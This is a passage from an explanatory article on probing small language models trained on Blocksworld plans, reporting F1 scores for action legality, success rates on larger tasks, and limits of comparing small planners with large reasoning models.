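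where x is the list of activations, w is a list of weights learned from labelled examples, and σ converts the weighted sum into a probability. One set of probes predicted whether the action was legal. Another predicted whether particular facts would be true after it, such as whether the hand would be empty.

Often, over 90% of the possible actions were illegal, so a probe could be right most of the time by classing every action as illegal. The researchers therefore used the F1 score, 2PR/(P + R), where P is the share of actions classed as legal that are legal, and R is the share of legal actions that the probe finds. By the middle layers, the scores for legality were close to the maximum of 1 for all three kinds of training.

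For facts, the probes predicted almost perfectly whether the hand was empty but did poorly on whether one block was on another, which is what a planner most needs to know. Emami and colleagues suggest that this may be partly because such facts are rarely true, which makes them harder for a probe to learn.

A successful probe shows that a simple calculation can extract the information from the model's activations, but not that the model uses the information. To test that, researchers would have to alter the activations and see whether the plan changes accordingly, which this study did not do. Probing Gemma before fine-tuning would also help show whether fine-tuning created the information. Even proof that the model uses the information wouldn't show whether it plans by a learned strategy or by search, since both depend on knowing which actions are legal.

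In their output probabilities, by contrast, the Blocksworld models trained on random walks ranked every legal action above every illegal one for 80% of test plans. The figure was 36% for models trained on walks without repeated states and 9% for those trained on optimal plans. A model with a low figure may still be able to tell which actions are legal. Training on optimal plans teaches it to choose one useful action and doesn't reward it for giving other legal actions a high probability.

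On tasks with more blocks than in training, information about which actions were legal was not enough to ensure that plans reached the goal. The table shows the percentage that did.

| Training plans | 6 blocks | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random walks | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Random walks without repeated states | 53 | 28 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Optimal plans | 59 | 31 | 14 | 6 | 6 |

The models trained on ordinary random walks never reached the goal, although over half of their plans contained only legal actions. The probes for legality still worked well on these larger tasks. As in the new domains, the models could follow the rules without making progress, so a probe that detects legal actions reveals little about how a model chooses among them.

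### Small planners and large reasoning models

The models in these studies range from seven million to nine billion parameters, and most write a plan without reasoning first. The step-by-step versions follow a fixed template. Large reasoning models are trained on far more varied material and can generate thousands of tokens of reasoning before answering.

The small models' failures are therefore weak evidence of what large models can do. None of the variants by Belcamino and colleagues solved a task in a new domain, whereas Gemini 3.1 Pro solved most of the renamed tasks in domains it showed no sign of recognising. The small models' successes are more informative, because they show that a model can produce short plans without searching at answer time or having memorised the solution. But they can't show that Claude Haiku 4.5 or Gemini works the same way.

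Testing a larger model whose training data are public, such as Olmo 3, would help close this gap. Researchers could search the data for each short plan the model returned, including versions with different names or a different order.
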